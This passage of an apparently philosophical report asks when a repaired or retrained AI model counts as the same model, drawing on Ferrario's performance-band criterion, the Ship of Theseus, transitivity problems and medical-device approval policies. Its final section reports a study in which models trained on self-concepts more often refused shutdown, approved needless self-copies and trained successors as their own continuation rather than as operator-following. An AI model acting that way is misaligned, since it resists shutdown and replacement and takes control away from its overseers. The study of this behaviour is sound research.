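- τ = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 70% but below 90%
- τ = 0 if accuracy is below 70%

Under Ferrario's formal definition, a system is the same at two times if its function, profile and level are the same at both. His introduction requires only "compatible" levels.

The bands allow some variation, so a system remains the same system if its accuracy drifts from 99% to 91%. But a fall from 90.0% to 89.9% makes it a different system, while a fall from 89.9% to 70.1% does not, because both figures are in the same band.

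### Can a system stop existing and come back?

Performance goes up and down, so under this criterion a system might stop existing and later exist again. If the threshold were 90% accuracy, a diagnostic model that fell below it every winter would stop existing each December and exist again each spring.

Ferrario replies that designers can define τ so that small variations don't affect it. He compares large drops to taking a watch apart. The gears on the table are not a watch, and if somebody puts them back together, the result is, in his view, a different watch. In the same way, retraining a system after a serious decline creates a new system out of the old one's material, so the old system doesn't come back into existence.

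This avoids the flickering, but it is hard to accept, because most people who collect a watch from the repairer believe they have got their own watch back. It also conflicts with Ferrario's own definition, which compares only two moments. If the diagnostic model is at level 1 in autumn, 0.5 in winter and 1 in spring, its function, profile and level are the same in autumn and spring, so by the definition it is the same system, with a gap in the middle. He mentions a continuous path between the two moments, but his formula does not require the system to stay at its level along that path. Adding that requirement would remove the conflict.

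One of his examples has the same problem. A bug makes a fitness app's advice worse for some users, so engineers replace its machine learning model. Performance returns to the original level under the same contracts. Ferrario concludes that the app did not persist, but the formula implies that it did. The theory therefore leaves unclear whether a system persists when a repair restores its earlier performance, which is the most important case for this report because many repairs are meant to do exactly that.

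### Five test cases

The table applies the four criteria to five changed models. "Function" has the looser meaning of purpose.

| Case | Same weights | Continuous history | Same function | Ferrario's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saved checkpoint restored exactly | Same | Disputed | Same | Same, if it performs at its old level |
| A network with its neurons reordered | Different | Same | Same | Same |
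| A damaged copy repaired with new values | Different | Same | Same | Depends on where the bands lie |
| An edited model with unchanged scores | Different | Same | Same | Depends on what the contracts cover |
| A repaired model running beside its original | Different | Both continue the earlier model | Same | Depends on their levels |

The restored checkpoint is a less simple case than it looks, because the service went from the original model to the edited one and back, while the restored file was never edited. Adriaenssen and Alma, in *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*, describe a seventeenth-century dispute over whether a thing that has stopped existing can come back. White argued that it can't, and Hobbes argued that it can, though Adriaenssen and Alma doubt that Hobbes's case is consistent. A saved copy mostly avoids the dispute because the file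 existed all along and only its use was interrupted. The dispute would return if somebody deleted every copy and then repeated the training exactly enough to produce the same weights. White's view implies that the result would be a new model with the same weights.

Restoring the weights also does not guarantee the same system under Ferrario's definition, because performance depends partly on the data the model is used on. If a hospital's patients have changed since the checkpoint was saved, the restored model's accuracy may now fall into a lower band.

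Reordering neurons is a problem for the same-weights criterion. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2) has two hidden units, which add the constants (0, −2) to the input, and its output weights are (1, −1). Swapping the two units changes these lists to (−2, 0) and (−1, 1). The file and its checksum change, but the output stays the same for every input. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

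A defender of the criterion who ignores the order of the units has the same reason to ignore some changes of scale. Doubling everything that enters a ReLU unit and halving what leaves it doesn't change the output, since ReLU(2x)/2 = ReLU(x). Any positive real number works in place of 2, so there are infinitely many such changes. Someone who ignores all of them is comparing what the networks compute rather than their weights.

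In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the original model scored 58.5% and the damaged copy scored 33.0% after its repair. The two would be at the same level if one band of τ ran from 30% to 60%, but not if a band began at 50%. The designers decide where to put the boundary, and no further study of the two models would reveal it.

Anand's gently edited model is a similar case. It kept its exam score but became worse at choosing between its memory and a document. It counts as the same system if the contracts mention only the exam, but probably not if they also cover that choice. Ferrario's criterion therefore misses any change that the tests behind it miss.

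The function column has the same entry in every row, so this criterion alone can't distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

### The repaired ship and the old planks

In the last case, a company repairs a copy of its model and keeps the original running on another server. This resembles an old puzzle about the ship of the hero Theseus. The Athenians preserved the ship for centuries by replacing its planks as they rotted, and according to Plutarch, philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. Hobbes added a second ship in 1655 by supposing that somebody had collected the old planks and put them together again in the same order. The repaired ship has the unbroken history, but the reassembled one has the original material. If both are the ship of Theseus, then one ship is two ships, which Hobbes called absurd.

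The repaired model corresponds to the Ship of Theseus with new planks, and the untouched original to the ship rebuilt from the old ones. They can't both be the same model as the earlier one, because then they would be the same as each other, and they give different answers to the same question at the same moment. A continuous history is therefore not enough for identity when that history can branch.

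Models can be copied, which makes the question easier for them than for ships in one way and harder in another. A plank can be in only one ship, so the second ship in Hobbes's story exists only because somebody dismantled the first bit by bit. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the untouched model has both the old weights and an unbroken history. That gives it a better claim to be the original than either ship has. But branching is rare for ships and routine for models, because developers make a copy before almost every repair.

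Robert Nozick proposed that when a self branches, it lives on in whichever later candidate is its best continuer (summarised in Hao and Ho, 2026, *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*). While the original model is still running, it is the best continuer, so the repaired model doesn't count as the earlier one. But if an engineer then deletes the original, the repaired model becomes the best continuer, although nothing about it has changed. It seems odd that the repaired model's identity should depend on whether the original still exists.

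Ferrario's definition gives a different answer. It compares systems that went into use at the same time, so strictly it does not cover a repaired copy launched later. If we set that aside, the repaired and original models are the same system whenever their levels are equal, even if they disagree on many individual answers. If the repair raises the copy to a higher level, the original system persists as the faulty model, not as the repaired copy.

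### Why "close enough" cannot be identity

Defining two models as the same if they differ on no more than, say, 5% of their answers leads to a contradiction. Such an equivalence margin may still be a sensible rule for deciding whether to release a repair.

Suppose two models count as the same if they differ on at most 50 answers in a 1,000-question test. Three successive repairs turn model A into B, then C, then D, and each repair changes 20 answers that the other repairs leave alone. Each version passes when a tester compares it with the one before, but C differs from A on 40 answers and D differs from A on 60. By this rule, A is the same model as C, and C is the same model as D. A would then have to be the same model as D, but they differ on more than 50 answers.

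In practice, later repairs may partly undo earlier ones, and D may end up closer to A. The definition still fails, because identity has to be transitive in every case. A smaller margin doesn't help either, since with a margin of 1%, three repairs of 0.4% each would produce the same contradiction. Only a margin of zero avoids it, but a language model's answers vary a little from run to run, so even an unchanged model can fail to count as the same as itself.

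Ferrario's definition requires equal levels because, he notes, a rule based on the distance between levels would easily violate transitivity. Equality is transitive, so his bands are logically sound, but they have sharp edges at 90% and 70%. Any transitive rule that tolerates some differences must have edges like these if small steps can lead from one accepted group of models to another.

### Comparing with one fixed model

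The usual remedy for drift is to compare every new version with one fixed earlier version. D would then fail, because it differs from A on 60 answers. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) interprets the EU's AI Act in roughly this way, using the first conformity assessment as the baseline for later versions.

This stops the chain, but it only tests whether a model is an acceptable version of A. Two acceptable versions can differ from each other by 100 answers, twice the margin, if each changed a different 50. A third version with 51 changes fails, even though it may differ from a passing one by a single answer. The rule is consistent, but which models it groups together depends on the choice of A.

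*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses a simulation to show the effect of the choice of reference. A maker keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic test, and each version is measured by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version can be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it is better on the other. In one scenario, the versions decline slowly. Each is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures switch roles with each version, so both fall by 1.25 points every two versions. In another scenario, the versions first improve a lot, then alternate between getting worse and getting better.

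| Compare each new version with | Final sensitivity, slow decline (start: 78.8%) | Final sensitivity, rise and fall (start: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing with the last version allowed the slow decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep, while comparing with the first version largely prevented it. But once the test had improved well beyond its starting point, the first version was too easy to beat, and the rule allowed much of the improvement to be lost. The policy that compared each version with all its predecessors, and also limited the overall risk of approving a bad one, did well in both scenarios. However, when every new version was a large improvement, this policy approved them more slowly, and average sensitivity over that run was 75.3%,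 compared with 77.1% when only the last version counted.

These simulations used an unchanging population of patients, so real drift could be harder to control. A repaired language model adds another difficulty, because its reference must not favour the fault and some of the reference's right answers become wrong as the world changes. Somebody will eventually have to choose a new reference, and each new choice adds another link to the chain. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

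### Perhaps identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit argued that we worry too much about identity. He considered cases in which one person's mental life branches into two, each continuous with the original. The two resulting people can't both be the original, for the same reason that two ships can't be one. But the original person has not obviously lost anything that death would take away, since their memories, character and plans all carry on. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, whether or not they add up to identity.

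For models, a similar view would replace the question in this section's title with several others: how many of the old answers remain, whether the fault is gone, and whether the safety evidence collected for the old version still applies. The answers can be matters of degree, which don't produce the contradiction. D can keep 94% of A's answers while C keeps 96%, and nobody has to say at which point A ended. A repaired model and its untouched original can each preserve different things without anyone having to decide which one is the same model.

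This seems right for most engineering decisions. But some decisions are all or nothing, such as whether a hospital may use the new version under the old approval, or whether a customer has to pay for a new licence. People who make such decisions still need a cutoff, even if the underlying facts are a matter of degree.

### Does the answer depend on who asks?

Hobbes thought that we have to consider what name we are using when we ask whether a thing is the same. A lump of wood and a ship may occupy the same place, but replacing half of the wood makes it a different lump and, perhaps, the same ship. "Model" is a looser word than "lump" or "ship". It may mean a file of weights to an engineer looking for a bug, an assistant with familiar habits to a user, and a certified product to an insurer.

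Ferrario describes two such disputes. In one, a company sells hospitals a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, the company retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds constraints to protect older patients, and extends its explanations. The hospital's own engineers change it further. Accuracy stays stable, and the company insists the system is the same. Many clinicians think it is substantially different and needs a full reassessment, and some no longer trust it.

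In the other example, an authority is buying face-recognition systems for two airports from one vendor. The two systems use the same models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs far more. The authority regards them as the same system because passengers queue anyway, while the vendor regards them as different.

By Ferrario's criterion, the triage system did not persist unless the original contracts had provided for the new constraints. In the airport case, the vendor is right if the contracts include speed and this puts the faster system at a higher level. If they cover only accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability, the authority has the better case. The criterion moves the dispute to the time when the parties write the contracts, which is still useful because neither side knows at that point which answer will suit it.

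The timing matters because people have reasons to prefer one answer. The company in the triage case saves the cost of an assessment if the system is the same, and the vendor earns more if its systems differ. If the answer depends on who asks, an interested party could tell the regulator that a repaired model is unchanged and tell the customer that it is new. Both claims might be true in different senses, so the party should have to say which sense it means.

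In their complaint, the clinicians also pointed out that the explanations for different patients now matched the outcomes in a tautological way. Anyone could check this, whatever they thought about the model's identity.

### Training models to say what they are

A model can also be asked whether it is the same model, and it will usually answer. Hao and Ho tested how far training determines such answers and what else changes with them. They trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it. Each version learned to describe itself as a different thing: its weights, the single running process with its conversation (called "instance"), the whole model family, the goal, or the preferences.

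Each version trained on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs. The answers defined what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, and when that self ends. The weights version, for example, learned that it ends when its weights no longer exist anywhere. Hao and Ho removed any text that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the data contained no statement that such an ending is bad.

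The models then responded to written scenarios. In one group, an operator proposed ending one thing, such as the current weights, and let the model decide. In others, the model had to say whether it considered an identical deployment elsewhere to be itself, and whether it would accept being shut down and replaced by that deployment or by an unrelated one.

| Version | Change in how often it refused to end what it identifies with | Called an identical deployment itself | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
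|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Every version became more protective of the thing it had learned to call itself. Of the 20 refusal rates for the other things, 14 went down, so the training did not cause a general resistance to change. The versions that could exist in several places also became more willing to copy themselves, approving a copy that served no practical need in 42% to 53% of cases, compared with 15% before training.

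The effect also appeared when the models could configure a more capable model to replace them. The family, goal and preferences versions chose to train the replacement as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases. Before the training, the models did so in 4% of cases and otherwise chose a replacement that would follow the operator.

The results are limited because the models only chose between options in a text and took no actions, and because each version came from a single training run. The starting point for gpt-oss is also uncertain, since it declined to answer most questions about its own deployment and reached a decision in only 9 of 64 attempts at the scenario about replacing its weights. The question about an identical deployment was close to the training material, which taught the weights version that anything with the same weights is itself, so its 70% is partly recall. The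 refusals and the choices about successors are more informative, because the training data never mentioned what to approve.

The experiment is also the best reason not to rely on a model's own answer to the question. Versions of the same models were given the same description of an identical deployment, and the preferences version called it "me" in 83% of cases while the instance version never did. The versions differed only in the 1,200 examples each had trained on, and a developer could produce either answer within 150 training steps. A repaired model's claim to be the same model as before may come from the repair data, from older training, or from the many human discussions of identity in its training text. None of these gives the model access to a log of its changes or a checksum of its weights.

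Such claims can still matter for a repair because they may predict how a model will respond to it. A developer who repairs a model without a backup replaces one set of weights with another and deletes every old copy. The weights version refused such replacements much more often. It accepted being shut down in 74% of cases when a deployment with identical weights would continue elsewhere.
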